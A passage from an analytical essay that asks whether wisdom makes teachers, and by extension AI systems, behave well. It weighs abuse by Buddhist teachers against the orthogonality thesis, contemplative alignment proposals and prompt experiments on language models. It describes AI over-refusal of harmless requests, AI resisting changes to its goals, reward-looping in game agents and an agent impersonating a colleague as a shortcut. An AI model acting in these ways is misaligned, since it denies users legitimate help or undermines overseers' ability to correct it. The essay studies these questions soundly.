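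The claim that awakened people never abuse anyone is untestable if misconduct is the only evidence that a teacher was not awakened, because abusers are then excluded by definition. A woman deciding in 1990 whether to study with Sasaki could not have used that definition to protect herself, since she would already have had to know what he did in private.

A definition based on conduct also depends on whose morality it uses. In 1989 a commentary from the Dharma Realm Buddhist Association made moral conduct the "litmus test" of whether a group was Buddhist, and said Tendzin had failed it. The commentary condemned him for knowingly infecting others, but also for being homosexual.

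Some Zen teachers have rejected the definition of enlightenment that requires moral goodness. When American students learned about Yasutani's wartime writings, Bernie Glassman, a teacher in the same lineage, wrote that anyone whose definition of enlightenment excludes antisemitism or militarism should change it. This position is consistent, but it means that enlightenment no longer guarantees good conduct.

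The reply also creates a problem for the traditions. Trungpa chose Tendzin, two heads of the Nyingma school endorsed Sakyong Mipham, and the Rinzai school authorised Sasaki. If none of these teachers was awakened, then the masters best qualified to recognise awakening could not do so reliably, and ordinary students have little hope of doing better. Defenders may answer, often correctly, that authority to teach or a title inherited from a previous life does not certify awakening. They would then need to say which teachers are certified as awakened, ideally before any misconduct comes to light.

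A fair test would be to ask senior teachers today for a sealed list of people they consider awakened, then compare it with complaints and investigations 20 years later. If someone on the list proved to be an abuser, defenders could no longer say that they had never considered him awakened.

### How common abuse is

The cases of Sogyal, Tendzin, Sakyong Mipham and Sasaki are strong evidence that endorsement by recognised masters does not guarantee that a teacher is safe, which is the form of the guarantee that students could use. They provide almost no evidence about whether awakening or long practice improves conduct on average. To assess that, researchers would need to know what proportion of all such teachers abuse students, and have a similar figure for comparable people who do not meditate.

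Suppose 50 of 1,000 teachers abuse students, a rate of 5%. If 10% of other leaders with the same power over their followers are abusive, meditation may have halved the risk. If only 2% are, the teachers are worse than comparable leaders. The public would read about the same 50 scandals in both cases, so the scandals alone can't show which is true.

The best-known attempt to count spiritual teachers' sexual relationships with students is a survey that the American Buddhist teacher Jack Kornfield published in *Yoga Journal* in 1985. He asked 54 Buddhist, Hindu and Jain teachers about their sex lives. Fifteen were celibate, and 34 of the other 39 (87%) said they had had a sexual relationship with at least one student. About half of the students he interviewed said such a relationship had damaged their practice and their self-worth.

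Kornfield's survey shows that sex between teachers and students was common in the circles he knew, and that it often did harm even when nobody called it abuse. The survey does not measure the rate of abuse, since some of the relationships were one-night stands and others led to marriage. Kornfield also did not choose the teachers at random, and their answers may have been incomplete.

About 6% of the American psychiatrists who answered a 1986 survey by Nanette Gartrell and her colleagues admitted sexual contact with a patient. That is far below the 87% figure for spiritual teachers, but the groups differed in more than meditation. Psychiatrists had a professional rule against such contact and could lose their licences, so they had reason both to avoid it and to conceal it. Many spiritual teachers had no such rule and met most of their potential partners through their communities. If anything,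 the comparison supports the importance of accountability.

Official figures have the same weakness when they lack a comparison. Tamil Guardian's *As nearly 300 monks face abuse claims, a prelate cries defamation* reports that Sri Lanka's child protection authority recorded accusations of child abuse against nearly 300 monks in three years, and that around 30 faced charges. Sri Lanka has tens of thousands of monks, few of whom claim to be awakened. The figures do not show how often other men with similar access to children face accusations, and they omit abuse that children never disclosed.

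Inferring safety from a lack of scandal is just as risky, because some cases stay hidden. Until 2012, anyone counting publicly disgraced Zen teachers in America would have put Sasaki among the good ones. A useful study would follow teachers from the day they received permission to teach, ask their students confidentially about misconduct every few years, and ask the same questions of therapists' clients or members of other religious congregations for comparison.

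## The argument that a wise AI would be a good one

Some writers think that wisdom makes any mind kind, including an artificial one. If they are right, an AI that understood the world well enough would want to help people even if nobody had taught it to, and its developers could worry less about which goals they gave it. This wisdom-implies-goodness argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently intelligent AI will understand reality better than any person does.
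2. Its understanding will include whatever bears on how to treat others, such as moral truths, the nature of the self or what other beings feel.
3. Any agent that fully understands these things wants to help others.
4. This wish outweighs the agent's other goals.
5. Therefore a sufficiently intelligent AI will be benevolent.

The first two steps are about what the AI would know. Most of the disagreement is about steps 3 and 4, which are about what it would want. Some authors defend step 3 by arguing that moral truth motivates anyone who grasps it. Others argue that selfishness depends on a mistake about the self, or that intelligence cannot grow very far without care. A more cautious group proposes that developers build contemplative insight into AI, because it may not arise by itself.

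### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known challenge to the argument is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI could be very good at planning, but its intelligence would only make it better at counting sand or making paperclips.

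Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and an AI that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a strong version of the orthogonality thesis from a weak one. The strong version holds that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak version holds only that each combination is possible in at least some environments. Only the strong version is vulnerable to cases in which an AI's circumstances give it a reason to change its own goals. Bostrom describes one such case, in which an AI whose goals other agents could inspect might adopt keeping its promises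 as a final goal so that they would trust it.

The thesis is about what is possible, and it contradicts only the claim that great intelligence guarantees good goals. It is consistent with a superintelligent AI being kind. It does not imply that a superintelligent AI would probably be harmful, or that developers could easily give an AI whatever goal they chose. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

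### Moral truth as a motive

A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can reply that Bostrom defines intelligence too narrowly. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. He might plan his week perfectly well, but something seems wrong with his preferences. The realist says that a mind that reasoned better than any human about physics and strategy would presumably also reason better about what is worth wanting.

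Bostrom answers that even if the man is irrational, he could still be extremely intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do. Similarly, there may be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, but an AI could be superb at planning and still be unable to fully understand them. A realist could accept this and insist that such an AI would not be wise. That would preserve the claim that a wise AI would be good, but people would still have to worry about powerful AIs that were not wise.

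In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines a more precise argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström. It combines three claims: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligent AI could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Philosophers call the last claim moral internalism. If all three are true, a superintelligent AI would apparently be motivated to act morally.

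These views are respectable. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

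Dung objects that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and does not predict how anyone will behave. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give sound advice, but never feel any inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such people can exist, but say that they are only using moral words, without making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, if a superintelligent AI said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

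This seems right, so internalism does not support step 3. Step 4 also has a problem, because many internalists think that other desires can override moral motivation. Someone may sincerely believe he ought to visit his mother in hospital and still stay at home to watch the football.

The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest argument that is harder to dismiss. As Dung reports, Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant facts may depend on each other. He points to psychopaths, who have some cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If the two kinds of learning do depend on each other, an AI with very broad abilities would normally acquire moral abilities too, though not necessarily.

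Dung answers that an AI could be the world's best moral reasoner and still have no wish to act on its conclusions. An AI that wanted only paperclips would expect to get fewer of them if it changed its goal, so it would have a reason to keep that goal. This argument refutes the idea that moral understanding guarantees moral motivation, but Railton's claim is about how minds usually develop, and only evidence from actual systems could settle that.

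People revise their deepest goals, as when a banker becomes a monk, but Dung suggests that this may not carry over to AI. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, and they can train it to pursue almost any reward they can specify, however pointless. Some systems playing video games have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because this scored points, becoming more skilled without adopting a more sensible goal. These systems were far from superintelligent, though, and Dung leaves open whether an AI could learn to solve a wide range of real problems from just any reward.

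Even if moral truth did motivate AI, its developers might not like the result. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective moral values, if they exist, whatever its designers wanted, and would be obliged to disobey conflicting instructions. People who hope that wisdom will make AI safe would therefore have to accept that it might also make AI disobedient.

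### Seeing through the self

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, bases his version of the argument on the self. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an excerpt from his 2012 essay *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2019) argues that everyone suffers from an "egocentric delusion", the impression that the world centres on oneself. Evolution favoured this impression because it helped our ancestors survive. But other people's feelings are as real as one's own, he says, so anyone who gives them less weight fails to grasp a fact about the world.

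Pearce compares a superintelligent mind to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. A mind with a much stronger and more general form of this ability would feel every being's pain as its own, and so could not wantonly hurt anyone. He thinks ordinary people who don't feel others' pain in this way are "quasi-sociopaths".

The argument applies only to minds that can feel. Pearce accepts that an AI with no feelings could turn the world's matter into bliss or agony without understanding what it was doing. He calls a mind fully superintelligent only if it understands experience from the inside. Qualia Computing, the blog that published the excerpt, also quotes him in *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) as saying that a superintelligence is by definition not ignorant of other subjects of experience.

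This resembles the reply that abusive teachers were never truly awakened. If an AI outwitted everyone and then harmed them, Pearce could say it was not a full-spectrum superintelligence. That might be correct, but it would not help someone deciding whether to switch the AI on. In a comment under Pearce's excerpt, the blog's author acknowledges that an AI without feelings could still take over the world.

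In another comment, G Gordon Worley III questions whether even a sophisticated AI would feel what others feel. People seem to understand one another partly by using the same mental processes they use to understand themselves, so imagining a friend's broken leg can be unpleasant. An AI could predict the friend's behaviour accurately by a different method, without feeling any discomfort.

A person can also share someone's pain without wanting to help them. A nurse who felt every patient's pain might work hard to relieve it, or might resign. Pearce himself expects that most people would find mutual mind-reading traumatic because so many private thoughts are unkind, unless they were permanently on a drug like MDMA. He blames this on human limitations that a superintelligent mind would not have. But this means that access to other minds is enough only if the mind is already disposed to respond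 well to what it finds.

Pearce's conclusion is also less reassuring for humans than it may sound, because he doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want meat-eating humans to continue in their present form. It might rearrange a person's matter into what he calls a "blissful smart angel", which some people would regard as killing that person.

### Care as the driver of intelligence

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) connects intelligence and compassion by defining both in terms of stress. It defines stress as the gap between a system's current state and its best state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it.

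On this view, a creature's intelligence depends largely on the range of things it can care about, which Doctor and colleagues call its cognitive light cone. A bacterium can try to manage the sugar concentration around it. A dog can care about much more, but probably not about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can work for goals beyond their own deaths. Someone who takes the bodhisattva vow, a commitment to help all beings everywhere and for ever, has a light cone with no limits. Doctor and colleagues therefore propose the vow as a design principle for AI.

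They mostly argue that care leads to intelligence, whereas the wisdom-implies-goodness argument depends on intelligence leading to care. They also suggest a connection in that direction, arguing that a system that wanted only knowledge would have no drive to change anything, so it might become passive and never reach superintelligence.

But the care that an intelligent system needs, by their definition, is only effort to close the gap between how things are and how the system wants them to be. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with paperclips would have this kind of care, along with a huge light cone and an intense concern for events thousands of years away. Intelligence may well require care in this sense, but compassion is concern for the interests of others, and the definition does not show that intelligence requires compassion.

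Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, is a harder case for Doctor and colleagues than a selfish tyrant. A tyrant who wants everything for himself has fairly narrow and predictable wishes, so his light cone is limited. Māra wants nothing for himself, only to stop every being from awakening, so his concern extends as far as the bodhisattva's. Doctor and colleagues reply that Māra wants things to stay as they are, which takes less intelligence than endlessly transforming the world.

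This reply is weak. Beings trying to awaken will keep finding new ways to do it, and Māra would have to anticipate and block them all, just as a prison governor has to keep up with every escape plan. Even if Māra were slightly less intelligent than a bodhisattva, he could still do enormous harm. The example supports the other side, because it describes a powerful mind with no selfish wishes and a terrible goal.

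Doctor and colleagues' biological example has a similar limit. Some cells are joined by channels that pass signals directly between them, so a cell cannot easily distinguish its own signals from its neighbour's. These cells cooperate because the self has grown, not because they have become less selfish. By analogy, thousands of copies of an AI might treat one another as a single self and still exclude people from it.

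### Building the insight in

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, another version of the *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* proposal, do not rely on AI becoming wise by itself. They expect external rules to fail once an AI is much cleverer than the people enforcing them, and want developers to give it four principles that would shape how it sees the world:

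- Mindfulness means continuously monitoring its own processes, so that it notices harmful new subgoals early.
- Emptiness means treating its goals, beliefs and values as approximations that depend on context and may need to change.
- Non-duality means recognising that the boundary between itself and others is a useful construction, with no fundamental division behind it.
- Boundless care means caring unconditionally about the flourishing of all beings.

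They suggest building these into an AI's architecture, writing them into a charter that the AI uses to criticise its own answers, or rewarding the AI for reasoning that follows them.

To make emptiness precise, Laukkonen and colleagues use active inference, a theory that explains both perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between what a system expects and what it observes. Their formula for this mismatch, the variational free energy *F*, is:

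F = ∫ q(s) log [ q(s) / ( p(o|s) · p(s)^α ) ] ds

The symbols mean the following:

- *s* is a possible state of the world, and *o* is what the system observes.
- *q(s)* is how probable the system now thinks each state is.
- *p(o|s)* is how likely the observation would be if that state were real.
- *p(s)* is the prior, or how probable the system thought the state was beforehand.
- *α* is the precision, which sets how much weight the prior gets.

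The integral sums over all possible states. The system adjusts *q(s)* to minimise *F*, which happens when *q(s)* is proportional to *p(o|s)* times *p(s)^α*. When *α* is 1, this is the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. When *α* is 0, the system ignores its prior completely.

Suppose an AI assigns odds of 9 to 1 that a road is open, then receives a report that is three times as likely if the road is closed. With *α* at 1, the report lowers the odds to 3 to 1. With *α* at 0.5, the prior odds first shrink to 3 to 1 (the square root of 9), and the report then makes them even. Laukkonen and colleagues associate emptiness with a low *α*, which lets new evidence change a system's beliefs more easily.

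In active inference, goals are priors too. A system with the goal of keeping people safe expects people to be safe and acts to make that true. Lowering *α* would therefore weaken an AI's goal of making paperclips, as the proposal intends, but it would also weaken the AI's good goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish good goals from bad ones. If the AI's priors favour outcomes in which nobody gets hurt by 81 to 1, an *α* of 0.5 reduces this to 9 to 1, and an *α* of 0.25 to 3 to 1. At 0, the AI is indifferent to whether anyone gets hurt. Śāntideva's argument has the same difficulty, since it is compatible with caring about nobody.

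Developers could lower *α* only for harmful goals, but they would first have to identify those goals, which is much of the problem the proposal is meant to avoid. An AI that held all its goals lightly would be easier to correct if its developers had made a mistake, but a criminal might also find it easier to persuade it to help make a weapon.

Boundless care is supposed to solve this. Laukkonen and colleagues give a second formula that adds other beings' well-being, *w*, and a precision, *γ*<sub>w</sub>, that they set high for signs of distress. A high *γ*<sub>w</sub> makes the system give heavy weight to evidence about distress, but a torturer also pays close attention to distress. The system would relieve suffering only if its priors favoured well-being, so someone would have to build in that preference and exempt it from the general loosening of priors. The benevolence would come from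 this added preference, not from insight into emptiness.

Laukkonen and colleagues largely concede this. They write that emptiness and non-duality "may not alone ensure benevolent motivations", and warn of "cold wisdom", in which a person or system grasps these ideas without becoming compassionate. They also admit that there is little direct evidence that non-dual insight makes people kinder. Their decision to make care a separate principle is consistent with the ReSource results.

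They are more optimistic about two other risks. They suggest people may misuse contemplative insight, as sinister gurus do, but that developers could make it intrinsic to a machine. This assumes developers could tell genuine insight from a good imitation, which Buddhist traditions have not managed to do reliably with their own teachers. They also suggest that a non-dual AI would be less willing to serve as a weapon, because in attacking others it would be at war with itself. Takuan drew nearly the opposite lesson from emptiness in his advice to a swordsman.

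*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with several of the same authors, is less sweeping. The team, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing. The paper presents this as an addition to work on preventing harm, and says that users and communities should decide for themselves what flourishing means.

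### What evidence about people can show

Trials of meditation cannot establish whether there are moral truths or what a superintelligent AI would understand. Evidence about people bears mainly on step 3. That step is a claim about any agent, so a single person who had full insight and remained cruel would disprove it, but evidence about people cannot prove it for machines. Some recognised Buddhist teachers may be counterexamples, though nobody can confirm that they had the insight.

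Disappointing results also apply better to AI than encouraging ones do. Almost everyone is born with some capacity for empathy. If insight into the self often fails to make even people kind, there is little reason to expect it to work in a system without that capacity.

Some human failures may not carry over to AI, however. A teacher who gropes his students may know that he is wronging them and do it anyway. An AI with no sexual desire, tiredness or taste for alcohol would not face the same temptations. This counts in the argument's favour, but lacking them would not give the AI a motive to help.

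People may already have a motive to care for others. A father who stops brooding about work may comfort his upset daughter because he loved her all along. Evolution gave people such attachments because those who cared for their children and cooperated with their neighbours left more descendants. As Bostrom points out, an artificial mind need not care about any of the things evolved creatures care about. Removing its self-concern might therefore uncover no concern for others.

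An AI may also have no self-concern to remove. The contemplative remedy is for creatures that fear death, want status and resent insults. Bostrom notes that designers could make an AI that placed no value on its own survival for its own sake. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would still usually try to survive, because it could not make more after someone switched it off. But it would melt itself down if that produced more paperclips than continuing to run. Realising no-self would not improve such an AI, because it already lacks the self-concern that the realisation is meant to remove.

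*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes making AI indifferent to its own continuation, and compares this to the Buddhist doctrine of no-self. It cites Buddhist arguments that people can give up attachment to the self and still pursue goals. If so, an AI without that attachment could still pursue a harmful goal. Indifference could make an AI safer by removing one reason to resist being switched off, but it would not improve what the AI does while it is running.

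It is unclear what an AI's self would be. Bostrom suggests that software that can copy itself, change bodies and swap memories may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. It would instead protect its final goals, because a future version with different goals would not pursue the present ones. The closest thing to human clinging might then be an AI's resistance to having its goals changed. Emptiness addresses this resistance, which is probably the best reason to take Laukkonen's proposal seriously. It would make an AI more open to correction, but whether the AI became better would depend on who corrected it.

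### Models trained on human text

Today's language models may be less alien to evolved people than the usual contrast between the two suggests, because they learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that such models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because the arguments they learn to imitate contain both. A good answer has to be acceptable as well as accurate. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that the probability of one proposing something as alien as destroying humanity to make paperclips is zero.

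The first part of this is plausible. A model trained on millions of letters, novels and advice columns has had many examples from which to learn how people comfort a grieving friend. Bostrom allowed that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, though he warned that the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. If an AI can also inherit human motives from text, reducing its self-focus might bring out care that it already has, as it may in people.

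The conclusion goes too far. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it would not be refuted even if every language model were kind. The probability also cannot be zero, since human writing includes Bostrom's paperclip example and a great deal of deliberate cruelty. A model that learns compassion from people can also learn vanity, revenge and fear of death from them. Developers then train it further with rewards, which can strengthen or weaken these traits.

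Studies of models' moral judgements do not settle how much the models inherit. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that making models ten times larger brought their judgements about 21% closer to human preferences. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models moved further from the human average, and that most models put more weight on care and fairness than people do. Both papers measured what models judged to be right, which can be very different from what an agent does, as Dung's professor of ethics illustrates.

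If language models turn out to care about people, that would not show that wisdom makes an AI good. Their care would have come from the people who wrote their training text and the developers who chose how to train them on it, so a more intelligent AI that learned in some other way might not care about people.

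## Contemplative prompts, self-dialogue and moral conduct in language models

Researchers can test part of the wisdom-implies-goodness argument by giving a language model a contemplative prompt and checking whether it behaves better. Such a prompt is a paragraph of text that usually asks the model to reason from mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. It affects only the current conversation and leaves the model unchanged, so the experiment is more like reading Śāntideva to someone before asking them a question than like giving them years of contemplative training.

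The results depend on what the researchers count as good behaviour. If a man asks a chatbot how to read his wife's private messages, a short refusal is safer than a moving paragraph about trust that ends with instructions, even if the paragraph sounds wiser. Neither answer shows how the model would act as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. An agent that manages a company's email might find that the quickest way to finish a job is to impersonate a colleague. Nobody has made a harmful request for it to refuse, so it behaves well only if it rejects the shortcut itself.

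### GPT-4o's scores for safety and wisdom

In 2025 Laukkonen and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used 100 requests from AILuminate, a collection of potentially harmful requests on subjects such as violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. GPT-4o answered each request once without an added prompt and once with each of six contemplative prompts. Four of the prompts each used a different principle. With the fifth, called prior relaxation, the model had to write about its own biases and the possible harms of different answers before replying. The sixth combined all four principles. GPT-4o also graded the answers out of 100.

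| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

The combined prompt had a large effect (*d* = 0.96), and every prompt except emptiness produced a statistically significant improvement.

However, 40 of the 100 points were for wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance, and the grading instructions called for more than a simple refusal. When a student wanted help cheating in a test, GPT-4o without a prompt just declined, which was safe but could earn few of the 40 points. With the boundless care prompt, GPT-4o sympathised with the student's stress and suggested talking to the teacher, which is more helpful but no safer. A rise of 38 points out of 100 in each of the scores for wisdom, empathy and guidance would account for the combined prompt's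 entire gain, even if no other score changed. Laukkonen and colleagues give results for each type of hazard but not for each criterion, so it is unclear how much of the gain was in safety.

The prompts also asked GPT-4o for qualities that the grader scored. The combined prompt, for example, asked for compassion and honesty about uncertainty. Kreplin and colleagues criticised some meditation questionnaires for the same reason.

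Some answers did become safer. When asked for the easiest way to attack someone's moral character, GPT-4o without the combined prompt suggested pointing out the person's unethical actions, though it added a warning about evidence. With the combined prompt, it recommended a respectful conversation. But contemplative ideas may not have caused this, because the combined prompt also included an instruction to consider what harm different answers might do, as any ordinary safety reminder would. Such a reminder, at the same length, would have been a good active control.

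The weak result for emptiness fits the objection that loosening an AI's goals does not give it better ones. The boundless care prompt scored 7 points higher than the emptiness prompt, enough to be significant by the test Laukkonen and colleagues used. But the grader rewarded empathy, and of these two prompts only the care prompt included an instruction to show it, so the scoring may explain part of the gap.

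### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A later version of the paper added an experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing.

Shimo's *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling* reports that the contemplative prompt's effect on cooperation in this experiment was above *d* = 7. Studies of people almost never find effects that large. But *d* is the average change divided by how much results typically vary, and a language model may play the same game almost identically each time. If cooperation rises from 50% to 85% and repeated runs typically vary by only 5 percentage points, *d* is 7. The result therefore doesn't show that the prompt is over 20 times as powerful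 as the ReSource project's compassion training, which had an effect of 0.30.

Shimo, a pseudonymous software developer, ran a similar experiment on three small models. Each model played 20 rounds against each of six simple computer opponents, with and without a contemplative prompt. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

| Model | All opponents, without → with prompt | Opponent that always defected, without → with prompt |
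|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.5% → 99.2% | 5% → 95% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 61.7% → 70.0% | 10% → 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% → 87.5% | 10% → 25% |

With the prompt, Qwen 2.5 lost 96 to 1 against the opponent that always defected. But against an opponent that defected once and then copied whatever Qwen did, Qwen could earn 57 points by continuing to cooperate, compared with at most 23 without the prompt. Its total score across all six opponents fell slightly, from 285 to 271. The prompt seems to have made Qwen cooperate with every opponent, including the one that always defected.

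Shimo concludes that more intelligent models resist contemplative prompts, but three models that each played once are not enough to establish this, especially as the two less responsive models were already more cooperative and so had less room to improve. Generosity in the game is also less informative in a language model than in a person, who may go home with less money for cooperating. The model has no use for points, so it gives up nothing by being generous.

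### Harmful and harmless requests

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested contemplative prompts on eight models from six companies, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It used harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. All three researchers had also co-written the paper that proposed the prompt. This conflict of interest is similar to that in the meditation trials in which an author taught the course, though it does not make the results wrong.

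The 300 harmful requests came from six scientific and medical fields. One was for a fake brochure promoting herbal tea as a cure for tuberculosis. The 250 harmless requests only looked dangerous. One was about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers.

Without any added prompt, the two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol almost always gave safe answers to the harmful requests, so the test could not show whether the contemplative prompt improved them. The other five models gave safe answers 36% to 72% of the time. The 171-word prompt sharply raised their rates and led to few extra refusals of harmless requests. The check for extra refusals left out one of the five, Qwen3 235B, because it was no longer available.

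The researchers also tried four short prompts that gave the models an identity: an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, and a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The tax evader prompt also made answers to harmful requests much safer, but mostly because the models refused far more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. If the researchers had tested only harmful requests, this prompt might have looked like another successful way to make models safer.

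The contemplative prompt passed this check, but the models may have become vaguer. The judge counted an answer as safe if it contained no useful information about the harmful request, even if the model had not refused. Answers to the harmful requests also stopped after 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, so a model that began with 150 words on the interdependence of all beings might have been cut off before it gave any harmful information. The test on harmless requests would not reveal this problem because it measured only whether a model refused, not whether its answer was useful. Researchers could test for vagueness by letting the models finish their answers and having people rate how useful the answers to harmless requests were.

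Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might work just as well. The identity prompts are a limited comparison because each was a single sentence that mentioned neither harm nor care. Comparing the contemplative prompt with 171 words of Stoic, Christian or plain safety advice would show whether its Buddhist ideas matter.

### The spiritual bliss attractor

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a document reporting how it had tested the model. When two copies of Claude talked freely to each other, they drifted towards profuse gratitude and increasingly abstract spiritual or meditative language. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points.

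Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for it in six of the original eight models and in Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran five conversations per model, and in each one two copies of the model exchanged 60 messages, starting with "Hello!". The researchers told the copies that they had complete freedom and invited them to pursue "whatever emerges naturally in the conversation".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each finished conversation into one of six phases. The first phase is ordinary, task-focused talk. In the next three, the models reflect on the conversation, discuss consciousness and reality, and express gratitude. The fifth phase contains spiritual language about oneness or emptiness, and in the sixth the messages shrink to a few symbolic words. The researchers counted the last two phases as spiritual bliss.

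Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B typically reached this state within the first 30 messages and stayed there. In one conversation, the Gemini copies ended by sending each other the word "Presence". Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly stayed in the earlier phases. Two copies of Grok discussed at length the hearings and appeals in a lawsuit about a flood. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth about a weaver and then discussed how to turn it into a PDF.

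A plausible explanation is that two copies of a model share the same habits and reinforce them. If one replies to a reflective remark with a slightly warmer and more abstract one, the other does the same, and after 30 rounds they are only thanking each other. The instructions may also have encouraged this kind of talk, since their wording resembles that of a meditation retreat.

The classification uses only the words in the conversation. A model that writes about oneness may not have experienced anything, and even in people, feeling connected is the weakest sign of prosocial behaviour.

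### Safer answers after long conversations

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then gave the models the harmful requests again, placing one of these conversations before each request as if it had just happened. Safe answers increased a lot in Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, modestly in Grok, and only marginally in GPT-4.1 nano. The Claude models already gave safe answers almost every time.

The increase was larger after conversations that had reached spiritual bliss, but this does not show that bliss made the models safer. Most of the conversations that reached bliss came from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while most of the others came from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano. If the first three models respond more to any long conversation, the results would look the same even if bliss had no effect. Self-selection causes a similar problem in studies of expert meditators.

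One follow-up experiment supports this explanation. The researchers had two copies of DeepSeek start with an arithmetic problem instead of a greeting. These conversations did not end in spiritual bliss, but DeepSeek still gave fewer harmful answers afterwards. Arithmetic is a good active control, and the result suggests that much of the benefit may come from having a long, calm conversation about anything. However, the experiment covered only one model and only the 50 biology requests.

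Gemini and DeepSeek did not refuse more harmless requests after their conversations, but Grok refused about six times as many, whether or not it had reached spiritual bliss. The researchers did not run this check on Qwen, so they cannot tell whether its safer answers came with more refusals of harmless requests.

A long conversation can also affect a model in ways unrelated to harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally answered all 42 questions in a survey about its worldview. It declined all 42 after its conversation with a copy of itself, a conversation that had not reached spiritual bliss. Its stated reason was that the conversation had shown how little it knew about its own nature, and that it would not now pretend to be certain.

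### Moral relativism and a positive outlook

Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested whether a model's beliefs affect its behaviour, using that survey and a shorter one about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive. On average, the models described the world as worse and more dangerous than people do. The contemplative prompt made their answers more positive. It also made the models more likely to say that truth is relative and that nature is conscious, and less likely to say that people are innately inclined to evil.

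The models may just have been repeating the prompt, which told them to hold beliefs lightly and to see all beings as connected. The Tibetan monastics may likewise have been repeating what they had been taught when they gave unanimous answers about their future selves.

A positive outlook does not seem necessary for safe answers. The researchers compared the model Llama 3.1 70B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After this training, the model described the world as less good and less safe, but it answered harmful requests more safely.

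The belief most closely linked to safety was moral relativism, which the survey described as the view that cultures create moral standards and that no external standard can judge them. Across combinations of models and prompts, the more a prompt moved a model towards this view, the more its safe answers tended to increase (rank correlation 0.66). This fits poorly with the argument that an intelligent AI will become good by discovering objective moral truths, because these models tended to become safer as they moved away from the belief that such truths exist.

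The link is weak evidence about the cause, because the researchers examined 39 aspects of the models' worldviews and highlighted the strongest associations. Moral relativism was also linked to refusing harmless requests (0.53), so both changes may reflect general caution. A model that avoids committing itself might decline both to endorse a universal moral standard and to give risky advice.

Relativism could still matter in a longer conversation. If a model believes that no culture's morality can be judged from outside, a user might persuade it to help by saying that his culture permits what he wants to do. The tests used single requests, so they could not show whether the models would resist this kind of persuasion.

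### A proposal for mental health

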